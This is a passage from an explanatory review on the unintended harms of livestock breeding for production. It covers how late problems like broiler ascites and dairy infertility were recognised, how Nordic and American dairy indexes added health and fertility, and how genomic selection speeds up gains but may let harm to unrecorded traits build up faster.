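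The detection lags were roughly 30 to 45 years. The first report usually came 20 years or more after intensive selection began, and general acceptance often took another 15 to 20. The dairy dates exclude the Nordic countries, where breeders acted earlier.

These dates are rough. Several harms have an acceptance date of 1998 only because Rauw and colleagues published their review that year. An equally thorough review in 1990 could have shortened some of the lags by eight years. The 1978 report on broilers' legs also attributed bone deformities to a lack of movement, so it documented the harm but did not warn about breeding.

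The dates when breeding companies changed their objectives are the hardest to check. The companies told EFSA which traits they select on, but they keep the weights secret. A company can therefore add a trait to its list but give it too little weight to stop that trait from declining.

Broiler breeders seem to have started selecting for sound legs before most people agreed on why legs were failing, since a breeder can select against a defect without knowing what made it common. Siegel, Barger and Siewerdt (2019), in *Limb Health in Broiler Breeding*, cite a 1989 paper on X-raying live birds to choose parents without tibial dyschondroplasia, the shin-bone disorder. Regulators were slower. The European Commission (2016) published its report on broilers six years after asking EFSA for advice, and attributed the delay to the time needed to obtain scientific and economic data.

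### Predicted in kind: fertility and fatness

Geneticists were studying fertility in meat chickens while the industry was still young. In *Heritability of Semen Quantity, Concentration and Motility in White Rock Roosters*, Soller, Snapir and Schindler (1965) set out to estimate how heritable semen traits were and how closely they correlated with growth. These are the main quantities a breeder needs to calculate a correlated response. They said they wanted the correlation because broiler lines were under strong selection for growth. Their motive was partly commercial, since an infertile rooster raises the cost of every chick.

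A 1965 thesis on the Virginia chicken lines, *Correlated responses and parameter changes in a bidirectional selection experiment*, examined how egg weight, egg production and age at first egg changed over seven generations of selection for body weight. In 1966 Soller and another colleague published a paper on growth, fertility and mating behaviour in males of the heavy Cornish breed. This work shows that geneticists knew to worry about fertility and how to study it, though it included no forecast of how far fertility would fall.

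Early results for semen were inconsistent. Rauw and colleagues cite a 1963 study in which roosters from a heavy line produced more semen than those from a light line, but their sperm moved less well. In another experiment, the heavy line's semen was worse on every measure in generation 15, but in generation 18 only the sperm concentration was clearly lower. Results for eggs were more consistent. A 1967 study reported that in broilers selected for weight over 15 generations, the share of fertile eggs that hatched fell by about 1.1% a generation. Later work found that 17.1% of the eggs from a heavy line were defective, compared with 2.4% from a light line.

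Heavy Cornish males seem to have failed more often because they could not mate successfully than because their semen was poor. Someone who forecast fertility from semen alone would have correctly predicted a decline but probably underestimated its size.

Breeders could manage the problem cheaply by rationing the parent birds' feed. In one experiment that EFSA describes, hens that ate as much as they liked produced only 28 chicks by 60 weeks of age, while rationed hens produced 134. Breeders also split their stock into male lines, which they selected mainly for growth and meat, and female lines, in which they gave reproduction more weight. Because these two measures let a company keep increasing growth and still sell plenty of chicks, more accurate forecasts in 1965 would probably have changed little.

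Experiments on mice pointed to fatness as well as infertility. Eisen (2007), in *Animal Breeding*, calls mice a "remarkably reliable predictor" of what happened to broilers. Mice selected for fast growth became less fertile and fatter, with high blood sugar and insulin, and broilers later developed similar problems. Roberts's review of laboratory animals had described much the same pattern in mice. But Eisen was writing in hindsight and already knew which mouse results to compare with broilers. Eisen does not list ascites or leg disorders among the matches.

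Harmful pecking in laying hens was also predicted. Griffing's 1967 theory explained how selecting hens on their own output could produce worse cage mates, nearly thirty years before Muir published results from group selection.

### Predictable if breeders had recorded the trait

Breeders could in principle have predicted most of the harms in the table, but they lacked the records or did not analyse them in time. Dairy infertility is the best documented. Rauw and colleagues list five studies from 1981 to 1989 that estimated the genetic correlation between a cow's milk yield in her first lactation and the number of days she took to conceive after calving. The estimates ranged from 0.37 to 0.68, so all five implied that selection for milk would lower fertility. General acceptance of this took roughly another decade.

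One reason is that direct experiments disagreed. Rauw and colleagues describe four, each lasting 16 to 20 years, that compared cows selected for milk with a control line:

- In one with only 20 cows, the selected cows took 217 days to conceive and the controls 74.
- In a much larger experiment with Jerseys, the figures were 110 and 99 days.
- The other two found no significant difference in the fertility measures they reported.

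A reader in the early 1990s could reasonably have concluded that the effect was large, small or absent. Farm records did not settle the question, because farmers decide when to inseminate a cow and often give high-yielding cows more chances to conceive. The correlations with disease were even less consistent. Most estimates linked high yield to more udder infections, but one correlation of -0.40 linked it to fewer.

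Pigs' legs would have been easier to monitor. A 1983 study scored the legs of 23,975 boars and found genetic correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 between leanness and worse legs. In a later experiment, 41.5% of boars from a line selected for lean growth had weak rear legs, compared with 28.1% of controls. A breeder who had scored legs from the start could have detected the correlation long before 1983.

The same is true of deep pectoral myopathy. Researchers estimated its heritability at 0.48, higher than that of many production traits, and found that affected birds were heavier and had wider breasts. The breeding companies told EFSA that the disease was no longer a problem in modern broilers, but this is their own account. Poultry World's *Genetic selection of poultry needs constant attention*, which reports on a review by the poultry scientist Doug Korver, warns that new performance-related problems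 are emerging.

Some traits are hard to record even when breeders know they matter. In femoral head necrosis, the top of the thigh bone breaks down, and Siegel and colleagues could diagnose it reliably only by killing the bird and opening the joint. EFSA cites a 2002 review that already considered it the most common leg disorder in broilers, but Siegel and colleagues' programme began selecting against it only in the sixth year of their data, probably around 2010. The disorder was more heritable than the other four they studied, but it hardly declined. Because diagnosis kills the bird, breeders have to choose among its siblings, which is less accurate.

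### When a correlation gives no warning

Recording a harm is not always enough to predict it. EFSA describes a 1996 study that estimated the genetic correlation between tibial dyschondroplasia and body weight at -0.01 to 0.10. Another study found correlations of 0.05 or less between weight and two common leg deformities. A breeder who used these values in the correlated-response formula would expect selection for weight to barely affect the birds' legs. Yet tibial dyschondroplasia was far more common in Havenstein's 1991 birds than in the 1957 strain.

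These results may differ because the correlation was stronger in earlier decades, or because selection for breast meat did more damage than selection for weight. The two strains also came from different founding stock, which may have contributed. Regular X-rays would have revealed the disorder as it spread, even if geneticists could not have forecast it, so good records might have shortened the delay in recognizing leg disorders.

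### Ascites and other surprises

Ascites seems the most likely of the side effects to have been a real surprise. Until about 1980, people knew it as a disease of chickens kept at high altitude, where the air contains less oxygen. It then appeared in fast-growing broilers near sea level. Rauw and colleagues explain that rapid growth requires more oxygen, while selection had made the heart and lungs smaller relative to the rest of the body. If a bird needs more oxygen than its heart and lungs can deliver, the heart may fail and fluid collects in the abdomen.

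Pig stress syndrome may also have been unforeseen. Van Marle-Köster and Visser link this disorder, which often leads to pale, watery meat, to selection for lean, fast-growing and heavily muscled pigs. Much of it traces to a single recessive mutation. Breeders who relied on average correlations between polygenic traits were unlikely to foresee that one rare variant would spread.

In 2004 Soller, who had been publishing on broilers for about forty years, and a colleague described a pattern in the side effects of broiler breeding. The problems came one after another, and each appeared at about the same time in all the main breeders' stocks. In their proposed explanations, selection and new management keep changing the conditions in which genes act, so different genes become important at each stage.

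A threshold is a simpler explanation for at least some of the harms. If every company increases growth rates at a similar pace, all their birds will reach the limits of their hearts and lungs within a few years of each other. Records would show few cases of heart and lung disease before that point, and perhaps no correlation with growth, but then the disease would quickly become common in every company's birds. A breeder that compared its stock with a competitor's would find nothing unusual at either stage.

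The timing is consistent with a threshold but does not establish one, because ill health can appear everywhere at once for other reasons. Companies serve the same markets, and their customers adopt new feeds and housing at similar times. Vets also find a disease more often once somebody has named and described it.

If thresholds are common, breeders need to test birds that are closer to the limit than their customers' birds, for example by raising them in harsher conditions. In an experiment that EFSA cites, ascites killed 4% of a commercial strain at comfortable temperatures and 41% in the cold, but it killed no birds of a slow-growing strain at either temperature. High-altitude farms may have served as an unplanned test of this kind in the 1970s, although nobody then had much reason to think ascites would later appear at sea level. Some companies now keep siblings of their breeding candidates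 in deliberately poor conditions and use the results in selection.

Breeding companies can see their customers' future birds in advance, because selection in a company's own flock takes about four years to change commercial broilers, by Pym's estimate. In Siegel and colleagues' lines, weight at 35 days rose by 44 to 58 grams a year. At that rate, the company's birds would be genetically about 175 to 235 grams heavier at that age than those on farms. A company that raised some of its birds under ordinary farm conditions could detect a threshold before its customers' birds reached it. If it waits for farmers to complain, four more years of selection will already be on the way to farms.

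### The 1998 review and its warning about DNA

Most of the findings that Rauw and colleagues collected had been in print for years, although they are often remembered for raising the alarm. They revealed the pattern by bringing together over 100 references on three species. Single papers on semen, shin bones or udder infections look like separate technical problems, but it is much harder to see them that way once they are collected.

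They also predicted that DNA techniques and new reproductive methods would let breeders select younger animals more accurately, which would speed up progress in production and might have "more dramatic consequences" for behaviour, health and immunity. They saw broilers as an early example of what could happen in other species. If a breeding programme needed to change direction, they thought commercial animals might take five to ten years to begin showing the difference.

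The forecast was right about how DNA would speed up selection, more than a decade before genomic selection became common in dairy cattle. But it is hard to evaluate, because Rauw and colleagues also wrote that selecting for more than production might prevent the harm. Damage under genomic selection would support their warning, while a lack of damage in programmes with broader goals would not refute it. By contrast, EFSA thought genomic selection could help, especially with traits of low heritability such as health and reproduction.

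### Warnings that proved wrong

A search of old journals for warnings about known harms will find some, but it leaves out warnings about harms that never arrived. In the mid-twentieth century, poultry geneticists were so worried that egg production had reached its limit that they held a conference about it. Maijala later found that hens had kept improving. In 1984 a Canadian journal published articles with titles asking whether pigs and dairy cows had reached their selection limits. Dutch cows' milk yield then rose by 30% between 1985 and 1996, according to figures given by Rauw and colleagues.

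Other predictions were partly right. Some researchers expected selection for lean, fast-growing pigs to delay puberty, because a young sow may need a certain amount of fat before she comes into heat. Rauw and colleagues cite two studies in which leaner pigs did reach puberty later. But a third study found that fatter pigs reached it later, and in all three studies faster-growing pigs reached it earlier.

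Some harms that look like side effects of breeding mostly have other causes. Sores on broilers' feet, which were widespread by the 1990s, are one example, even though the birds' weight seems an obvious cause. In Sweden their prevalence fell from 11% to 6% within two years of the start of a monitoring programme in 1994. Better litter management can reduce sores that quickly, but breeding usually can't. A later study estimated the genetic correlation between foot sores and body weight at only -0.08. Breeding may still contribute, since slow-growing birds had milder sores than fast-growing ones in a direct comparison.

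A fair test of foresight would count failed predictions as well as successful ones. Eisen cites a 1990 summary of selection experiments on poultry and rodents that comes close to this. About 90% of the experiments that selected for body weight or growth led to lower fitness, more body fat or both, while only 15% of those that selected for feed efficiency had an unfavourable result. A geneticist who warned about every selection programme would therefore have been wrong about most of the feed efficiency experiments. The 90% somewhat overstates the harm, because extra fat does not always damage an animal. Still, by 1990 breeders had good reason to expect problems from selecting for growth, whether or not they could predict which disease would appear next.

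### Who was looking

The date given for a harm also depends on who was looking for it. Rauw and colleagues date ascites at low altitude to about 1980, while Pym describes it as a disease of cold, high places until it increased in the 1990s. Both could be right if the first cases were rare or occurred in only a few countries. Choosing the later date would make the detection lag look ten years longer, or ten years shorter if the lag is measured from the first cases.

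Lameness in British broilers is a more troubling example, because three surveys gave very different figures. In 1992 researchers reported that 26% of birds in a handful of flocks walked poorly, scoring 3 or more on a scale from 0 to 5. A survey of 79 flocks between 1994 and 2000 put the figure at 2.5%. A study carried out in 2006 on 51,000 birds in 176 flocks found 27.6%. Lameness probably didn't nearly disappear and then return. EFSA notes that the samples differ and that scores depend on who assigns them, and it declined to infer a trend. Someone who had seen only the 79-flock survey could have concluded in 2000 that the industry had largely solved the problem.

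## Dairy cattle bred for health and fertility: Nordic and North American records

Norway's selection index for dairy cattle has included fertility since 1972, while the main American index has included it only since 2003. Both countries were breeding for more milk between those years, so comparing their herd records helps test whether a broader index prevents side effects. The test is rough because the countries also differ in breed, climate, milk policy and rules on medicines.

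### How Norway came to select for health

Norway was also early to select against mastitis, an inflammation of the udder. In *Present and Future Uses of Selection Index Methodology in Dairy Cattle*, Philipsson, Banos and Arnason (1994) call it by far the most costly infectious disease of dairy cows. They put its heritability at only about 0.02 to 0.05, so breeders need disease records on many daughters of each bull.

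Norway began collecting such records in 1975. Each animal has a health card that lists its veterinary treatments from birth to slaughter, according to *More than 30 years of health recording in Norway* (Heringstad and Østerås, 2013). Few treatments go unrecorded because only vets can prescribe animal medicines in Norway. The same paper cites a check that found 10 to 12% of health events missing, and *Medical treatment of mastitis in Norwegian cows* (Møkkelgård, Toftaker and Holmøy, 2024) puts the share of cattle treatments on record at about 96%. The groups of daughters are also large, averaging nearly 600 per bull in *Responses to selection against clinical mastitis in the Norwegian cattle population* (Heringstad, 2001), which analysed more than 1.2 million daughters of 2,043 bulls.

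Kargo, Aamand and Pedersen (2015) argue in *Breeding for improved fertility and udder health* that recording on this scale costs too much for breeding alone, so farmers must also find the records useful for managing their herds. Farmers' ownership of the breeding company may also have helped. VikingGenetics, which breeds cattle for Denmark, Sweden and Finland, belongs to 25,000 farmers in those countries, according to its *The successful balance between health and production*. These farmers bear the cost when their cows are infertile or ill, so they have a reason to want healthier cows as well as more milk.

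Sweden introduced an index of twelve traits in 1975, including fertility and stillbirths. Sweden and Finland were recording diseases before 1985, and Denmark started in 1990. Philipsson and colleagues reported on a 1992 survey in which twelve countries had an index that went beyond milk, but only the Nordic ones included fertility and health. Most of the others had no breeding values for these traits, often because they lacked the records or kept them in separate systems. Philipsson and colleagues also suspected that breeders had ignored the traits because of their low heritability, without checking how much useful genetic variation there was. Denmark, Finland and Sweden have shared one index since 2008, and Norway has kept its own.

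### A small weight was not enough

Norwegian breeders added mastitis to their selection index in 1978, with a weight of less than 3%. Heringstad found no genetic improvement in mastitis among bulls born between 1974 and 1990. The bulls chosen to father the next generation of bulls had, on average, no better genetic merit for mastitis than the rest. After breeders gave mastitis more weight, improvement began with sons born from 1990 onwards. By 2013 its weight was 21%, compared with 28% for milk production and 18% for fertility. Genetic merit for both mastitis and milk improved between 1990 and 2010, although the genetic correlation between mastitis and protein yield was an unfavourable 0.4.

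The flat trend before 1990 may still have been an achievement, since selection for milk alone should have made mastitis more common. Philipsson and colleagues calculated that a trait can get worse even when it is in the index. Assuming 150 daughters per bull and realistic economic weights, they found that one round of selection on protein yield alone raised protein by 15.3 kilograms and mastitis by 2.9 percentage points, and lowered fertility by 2.6 points. An index with all three traits raised protein by 12.3 kilograms and fertility by 1.2 points, but mastitis still rose by 0.6 points. Holding both mastitis and fertility steady would reduce progress in production by 12 to 15%.

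In a column for Ag Proud, Heringstad reports that veterinary treatments of Norwegian cows fell from 1.3 per cow per year in 1990 to below 0.4, mainly because of fewer mastitis cases. Heringstad, who works half-time for Geno, the organisation that breeds Norwegian Red cattle, credits breeding with a considerable part of the fall. But over the same period, farmers' organisations campaigned against unnecessary use of antibiotics, and vets changed their criteria for treating cows. If vets leave mild cases untreated, the herd will look healthier in the records even if the cows are just as ill.

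Heringstad and Østerås cite a finding that recorded mastitis and sales of udder antibiotics moved in parallel over thirty years. This suggests the treatment records are complete, but it doesn't show that disease fell, because both depend on what vets decide to treat. Breeding values are better evidence, because a general change in treatment affects them much less.

### Separate lines for protein and against mastitis

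Norwegian researchers also bred experimental lines using bulls from the national programme. From 1978 to 1989 they selected one line for high milk production and another for low. In 1989 they started a line selected for high protein yield and another selected against mastitis.

Heringstad, Klemetsdal and Steine (2007), in *Selection Responses for Disease Resistance in Two Selection Experiments with Norwegian Red Cows*, estimated the results from the records of 2.7 million cows. After five generations, the protein line's genetic risk of mastitis was 10 percentage points higher than the anti-mastitis line's, and its genetic risk of ketosis, a disorder of cows short of energy, was 1.5 points higher. Genetic merit for protein yield rose in the protein line and fell in the anti-mastitis line. In the earlier experiment, the genetic risks of mastitis, ketosis and retained placenta rose in the high-milk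 line. These are differences in breeding values, which predict how often the cows should fall ill, not counts of actual cases.

Measurements of the cows' milk agree with the prediction. Milk from an infected udder contains more white blood cells, which researchers measure as the somatic cell count. Unlike a treatment record, this count does not depend on a vet's decision. Heringstad, Wethal and colleagues, in *Selection against clinical mastitis changed the level of somatic cell count*, analysed 99,241 milkings of 173 cows and found counts about 15,000 to 24,000 cells lower in the anti-mastitis line.

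Selection against mastitis might have its own side effects. *Reduced Levels of Total Leukocytes and Neutrophils in Norwegian Cattle* found fewer white blood cells in the blood of the anti-mastitis line around calving, although none of the cows had an udder infection at the time. This could mean weaker defences, but it could also reflect these cows' lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol, since cows with less cortisol had fewer white cells in both lines. The low risk of mastitis is reassuring about the udder but is weak evidence about resistance to other infections.

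Part of the conflict between milk production and udder health may come from a single stretch of DNA. *Molecular characterization of a long range haplotype affecting protein yield* (Sodeland, Grove and colleagues, 2011) traces it to a Holstein-Friesian bull that Norway imported from Sweden in the 1970s. Researchers think it improves the protein content of milk but makes mastitis more likely, and selection for milk has probably spread it. The two effects map to slightly different places on the same chromosome. If different genes cause them, breeders could eventually find animals with the improved milk protein but not the added risk of mastitis.

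### The fertility that Norway did not select for

Norwegian breeders measured fertility by the non-return rate, the share of cows that farmers do not have to inseminate again within about two months. Refsdal found that the rate rose from 68.1% in 1985 to 72.7% in 2005, while the number of inseminations per animal fell from 1.8 to 1.6.

Other aspects of fertility got worse. The average time from calving to first insemination rose from 79 days in 1990 to 86 in 2005. The share of inseminated animals that farmers culled for poor fertility fell from 6.0% in 1989 to 4.6% in 1996, but returned to 6% by 2005. Refsdal attributes the longer wait mainly to farmers' decisions and management, and partly to a small genetic decline. A cow that comes into heat late but conceives at her first insemination has a perfect non-return record, so selecting on that record does little to prevent late heats.

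The non-return rate also overstates how many cows are pregnant. *The Significance of Sustainable Breeding and Management Programs on Reproductive Performance* (Garmo, 2009) reports a field study in which 72.5% of animals did not return, but only 63.7% were pregnant six weeks after insemination and 57.2% calved. The gap between non-return and pregnancy was wider in older cows.

Garmo also compared how soon the ovaries became active again after calving in cows selected for low milk yield, high milk yield, or both high yield and fertility. Cows selected only for high yield took longer than the low-yield cows, and those selected for both traits were in between, so adding fertility to the objective had undone part of the delay. The high-yield cows' shortage of energy after calving explained only part of the difference, so better feeding would probably not remove all of it.

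Some countries have considered selecting for an early return of ovarian activity. Garmo warns against using it as the only measure of fertility, because cows whose ovarian activity returned very early were more likely to have a disorder in which the ovary fails to go on to the next cycle. The shared Nordic index instead combines the non-return rate, the number of inseminations, and the time to the first and last insemination. The Swedish records also include how strongly a cow shows heat.

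### How the American index changed

The US Department of Agriculture's first economic index for dairy cattle, published in 1971, contained only milk and fat. *Response to alternative genetic-economic indices for Holsteins across 2 generations* (Norman, Wright and Miller, 2010) lists the later versions. The table gives each trait group's share of the total weight.

| Year | Milk, fat and protein | Productive life | Cell count | Pregnancy rate | Body shape and calving |
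|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1977 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1994 | 74% | 20% | 6% | 0 | 0 |
| 2000 | 62% | 14% | 9% | 0 | 15% |
| 2003 | 55% | 11% | 9% | 7% | 18% |
| 2006 | 46% | 17% | 9% | 9% | 19% |
| 2010 | 35% | 22% | 10% | 11% | 22% |

Genetic merit for pregnancy rate fell every year from 1971 to 2002, though more slowly after 1994, when evaluators introduced productive life, a measure of how long a cow stays in the herd. It then rose in each of the next four years. Genetic merit for cell count had also been getting worse, and it began to improve after its weight in the index was increased in 2000.

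Fertility began to improve too soon for the 2003 index to have caused all of the improvement. Pregnancy lasts about nine months in cattle, so most cows born in 2003 were conceived before farmers could use the new breeding values. Earlier selection for productive life probably contributed, because infertile cows leave the herd early and productive life is closely correlated with fertility.

Norman and colleagues tested this by ranking 106,471 bulls on each index in retrospect. They then compared cows whose father and maternal grandfather both ranked high with cows whose father and maternal grandfather ranked low. These are the advantages of the high-ranking group:

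| Index | Milk | Protein | Pregnancy rate | Productive life | Stillbirths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | +1,366 kg | +31 kg | −1.7 points | +2.2 months | −2.0 points |
| 1994 | +755 kg | +24 kg | +0.1 points | +5.8 months | −2.3 points |
| 2006 | +219 kg | +11 kg | +1.2 points | +6.3 months | −4.6 points |

The 1994 index included productive life but not fertility, yet it stopped the decline in fertility. Productive life was therefore a useful proxy for fertility, which nobody was yet evaluating.

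The 1971 index harmed only some of the traits it left out. Of the five traits outside milk production that Norman and colleagues measured, pregnancy rate and cell count got worse, while productive life and calving ease improved and stillbirths became less common. Productive life may have improved partly because farmers tend to keep their best milkers, but this would not explain the easier births.

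The American correction was slow at first. The designers of the 2006 index expected it to raise pregnancy rate by 1.4 percentage points a decade. Cows born in 1971 had breeding values 5.8 points above the scale's zero, which evaluators had set using much later cows. Regaining that difference at the predicted rate would take about forty years, though genomic selection has allowed faster progress since 2009. Cell count has continued to improve, according to *Advances in dairy cattle breeding to improve resistance to mastitis* (2020).

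### The price in milk

National averages depend heavily on feed and prices, but they suggest that breeding for health need not reduce milk yields much. In figures VikingGenetics published in about 2017, cows averaged 9,740 kilograms a year in Sweden, 9,705 in Denmark and 9,542 in Finland, compared with 8,430 in England and Wales. Norway's average was only 7,377. Refsdal blames Norway's low yields mainly on policies that gave farmers little reason to feed their cows for more milk, and considers the breed capable of much more.

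A trial in Northern Ireland gives a better estimate, because Holstein-Friesian and Norwegian Red cows lived on the same farms. Researchers followed 221 cows of each breed on 20 farms for up to five lactations (Ferris, 2012, *A comparison of the performance of Holstein-Friesian and Norwegian Red cows*). In the first three lactations, the Norwegian cows gave 4% less milk but matched the Holsteins in fat and protein combined. Ferris estimated that the Norwegian cows earned £78 more profit per cow per year. In a separate study with very generous feeding, however, the Holsteins produced more.

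The American comparison shows a larger sacrifice of production gains. Under the 2006 index, the high-ranking cows' advantage in protein was about a third of what it was under the 1971 index. This fits Philipsson and colleagues' calculation that the sacrifice depends on how much breeders want to improve health and fertility. The 2006 index was meant to improve fertility and udder health, which requires giving up more production gains than keeping them steady.

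### How much of the difference is due to breeding

VikingGenetics uses disease figures to market its bulls' semen in Britain. For 2017 it gives mastitis rates of 14.2% for Danish Holsteins, 8.3% for Finnish ones and 7.5% for Swedish ones, against 32 cases per 100 cows a year in Britain. The British figure is not directly comparable, because it counts cases and one cow can have several. The Danish rate is nearly twice the Swedish one, even though the two countries had shared an index since 2008. Management, recording or treatment can evidently differ greatly even between countries with the same breeding goal.

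Strict rules on medicines also complicate the comparison, because they may reduce the number of treatments and so make cows look healthier. But VikingGenetics says limited access to antibiotics also forced the Nordic industry to find other ways to keep cows healthy, including breeding. If so, regulation helped broaden the index, and a country that copied the index without the rules might not stick to it.

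The company's description of its index, which puts health and fertility at 50% of the weight and production at 30%, also needs checking. *Population Differentiation and Polygenic Selection in the Finnish Ayrshire Cows* (Sarviaho, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) gives the current weights for red breeds as 1.02 for yield, 0.36 for fertility and 0.26 for udder health. The two sets of figures come from different years and may count traits differently, but yield still has the largest single weight.

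Philipsson and colleagues compare bulls born between 1978 and 1987 in Sweden's two main breeds, which gave about the same amount of milk. Breeders of Swedish Red cattle used the national index, and genetic merit for fertility held steady or rose slightly. Breeders of black-and-white cattle often ignored the index and used foreign Holstein bulls, and fertility fell. Climate, milk policy and medicine rules were the same for both breeds, so they cannot explain the different trends. However, mastitis did not become more common in the black-and-white cows, perhaps because the foreign bulls also improved udder shape.

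Kargo and colleagues compared cows in 39 Holstein herds. The half with better index scores as heifers had five fewer days between first and last insemination than the other half. The effect is modest, but differences between breeds or countries cannot explain it.

The Norwegian cows were also healthier in the Northern Irish trial. Farmers culled 11.8% of them for infertility and 4.1% for mastitis, compared with 28.5% and 9.0% of the Holsteins. At first calving, 4% of the Norwegian cows' calves were stillborn, compared with 13% of the Holsteins'. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of Norwegian breeding, because the researchers imported heifers from the top 10% of the Norwegian index and compared them with Holsteins from the farmers' own herds. The breeds also had different ancestors, so selection since the 1970s may not explain the whole gap.

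The trial also showed that the broad Norwegian index had not prevented poor udders. Farmers culled 6.8% of the Norwegian cows for this reason, compared with about 1% of the Holsteins. A supporting ligament seemed to be weak, and the problem was more common in later lactations on farms with generous feeding and high yields. Norwegian breeders have since raised the weight on udder shape to 15%.

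## Genomic selection: faster gains and less time to notice harm

Dairy breeders used to judge a bull mainly by his daughters, so they had to wait until the daughters had calved and given milk. Since about 2009 they have been able to judge him from his DNA soon after birth. This has made dairy breeding much faster, but any harm from selection can also build up faster.

### How genomic selection works

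Genomic selection starts with a reference population, a large group of animals with both DNA tests and performance records. *Genomic dairy cattle breeding* (Mark and Sandøe, 2010) describes a test that reads about 50,000 markers, places where DNA differs between animals. A statistical model estimates how much each marker adds to or subtracts from a trait. Most markers have no effect themselves but are linked to nearby genes that do.

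Breeders then test a newborn calf and add up the effects of the markers it carries. If one marker adds 4 kilograms of milk per copy and another subtracts 3, a calf with two copies of the first and one of the second gets 8 − 3 = 5 kilograms from the two markers. The total over all markers is the calf's genomic breeding value, and breeders can use it to rank calves years before any of them has a record.

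In the Nordic countries these values had an accuracy of about 0.7 for young bulls, compared with more than 0.9 for bulls whose daughters had records. The shorter generation interval more than makes up for the lower accuracy, because yearly progress is proportional to accuracy divided by that interval. An accuracy of 0.9 with an interval of six years gives 0.15, while 0.7 with three years gives 0.23, about 55% more.

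### Faster gains in dairy cattle

The United States published its first official genomic evaluations in January 2009. Within a few years, most inseminations used bulls that had only genomic evaluations, according to *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle* (2022). *The effectiveness of genomic selection for milk production traits* reports that American generation intervals were about seven years for fathers and four for mothers before genomic selection. Five years later, the interval was about three years for both parents of bulls, but still five years for the fathers of cows. In later data shown by Misztal and Lourenco, two of the American intervals had fallen from 9.4 and 6.0 years to 2.2 years.

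Yearly genetic gains in American milk traits rose by 50 to 100%, and gains in some low-heritability traits became three to four times as fast, according to *Revolutionize livestock breeding in the future*. In *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals*, García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues (2016) found that genetic trends for fertility, lifespan and udder health improved rapidly in the national database. Low-heritability traits benefit most because breeders previously knew little about a young animal's merit for them, and DNA now lets breeders draw on the records of thousands of other animals.

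Fertility, by then part of the American index, improved faster under genomic selection, so faster selection did not simply mean more damage. But fertility had been improving very slowly before, and even a fourfold increase left the rate modest.

Consistent results from national databases in several countries are strong evidence that breeding became faster. *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* (Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues, 2019) found that yearly gains in France rose by 50% in Montbéliarde bulls, 71% in Normande and 33% in Holstein. The Holstein generation interval had halved, which would have doubled the yearly gain if the gain per generation had stayed the same. The gain per generation must therefore have fallen by about a third.

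### An early warning about unmeasured traits

Mark and Sandøe expected genomic selection to improve cows' welfare where breeders recorded health and to harm it where they did not. They modelled an index with one production trait and two health traits, both unfavourably correlated with production. The table gives the expected genetic change in hundredths of a standard deviation.

| Method | Second health trait recorded? | Production | First health trait | Second health trait |
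|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Yes | +25.5 | +0.32 | −0.65 |
| Traditional | No | +27.5 | +0.43 | −1.66 |
| Genomic | Yes | +34.8 | +2.59 | +0.44 |
| Genomic | No | +35.5 | +2.50 | −1.82 |

Switching to genomic selection made the unrecorded trait decline only about 10% faster. Not recording the trait had a much larger effect, and the resulting loss rose from 1.01 under traditional selection to 2.26 under genomic selection. However, the four cases differ only in the information breeders have, so the table leaves out the effect of shorter generations. If breeders also halved the generation interval, the unrecorded trait would decline more than twice as fast per year as under traditional selection.

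The model's assumed accuracy of 0.7 for every recorded trait favours genomic selection. The model also assumes that the two health traits are favourably correlated, so selecting for the first gives the second some protection. In 2010 most countries outside the Nordic region did not systematically record diseases. Mark and Sandøe therefore thought genomic selection might, for the time being, be worse for cows than the older methods.

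Mark and Sandøe also warned about new mutations. Breeders estimate marker effects from past records, so a harmful mutation that has just appeared does not lower a calf's estimated breeding value. If the mutation causes trouble only when a cow calves or gives milk, a bull could spread it for two generations before anyone saw the effect. Daughter testing would have caught many such cases. Shorter generations also weaken natural selection against faults that appear late in life, because animals have already reproduced by then. Mark and Sandøe advised breeders to use cautious schemes until researchers had studied the long-term effects.

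### Why pigs and hens are at greater risk

Misztal and Lourenco think genomic selection is riskier for pigs and chickens than for dairy cattle, because breeders have fewer fertility records for them. In their slides, they report about one fertility record for every production record in cattle, one for every 15 in pigs and one for every 200 in laying hens.

A formula for accuracy shows why this matters. It underlies the method of Gowane, Hidalgo and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic parameters via predictivity in large populations under strong genomic selection*:

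r = √(N × h² / (N × h² + M))

N is the number of animals with both records and DNA tests, and M is the number of stretches of DNA that animals inherit more or less independently. *Changes in Genetic Parameters and Accuracy of Genomic Selection* (Hidalgo Moreno, 2021) cites an estimate of about 5,000 such stretches in pigs.

Suppose a company has 150,000 records of a production trait with a heritability of 0.30. The formula gives an accuracy of 0.95. If fertility has a heritability of 0.10, its accuracy depends on how many records the company keeps:

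| Fertility records per production record | Fertility records | Accuracy for fertility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150,000 | 0.87 |
| 1/15 | 10,000 | 0.41 |
| 1/200 | 750 | 0.12 |

With equal numbers of records, the company can select almost as accurately for fertility as for production. But at the ratio for hens, it can hardly select for fertility at all, however much weight the index gives that trait. The formula leaves out what breeders learn from an animal's parents, so it understates accuracy when records are scarce, but including that information probably wouldn't change the ranking.

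Misztal and Lourenco give an example with 1,000 sows per generation and 15 piglets per sow. Over four generations of genomic selection, growth improved by 0.65 standard deviations a generation and the number of piglets born dead by only 0.02. They also point out that animals that die young may never have a DNA test. Breeders then lack data on those animals, which they need to select against early death.

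### Industry reports of harm

In *Potential negative effects of genomic selection* (2024), Misztal and Lourenco write that recent unofficial reports describe more frequent problems in secondary traits. Their slides list the problems:

- lower sow survival in pigs
- worse feet and legs in beef cattle
- short teats, more calf deaths and greater sensitivity to heat in dairy cattle
- weaker disease resistance in several species

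These reports are much weaker evidence than the dairy databases because they are informal and do not separate the effects of breeding from those of housing, disease or better record-keeping. Misztal and Lourenco leave open whether the cause is single recessive genes or genes that affect several traits.

In *A Holistic Approach to Breeding for Enhanced Sow Longevity*, Dunkelberger (2024), who works on pig breeding at the company Topigs Norsvin, confirms that sow mortality had risen steadily over the previous decade. Dunkelberger attributes the rise to both genetic and non-genetic causes. Farms record the reasons for losing sows inconsistently, and they differ in so many ways that their data often can't be analysed properly. Although the rise in deaths is well supported, genomic selection's share in it is therefore unknown.

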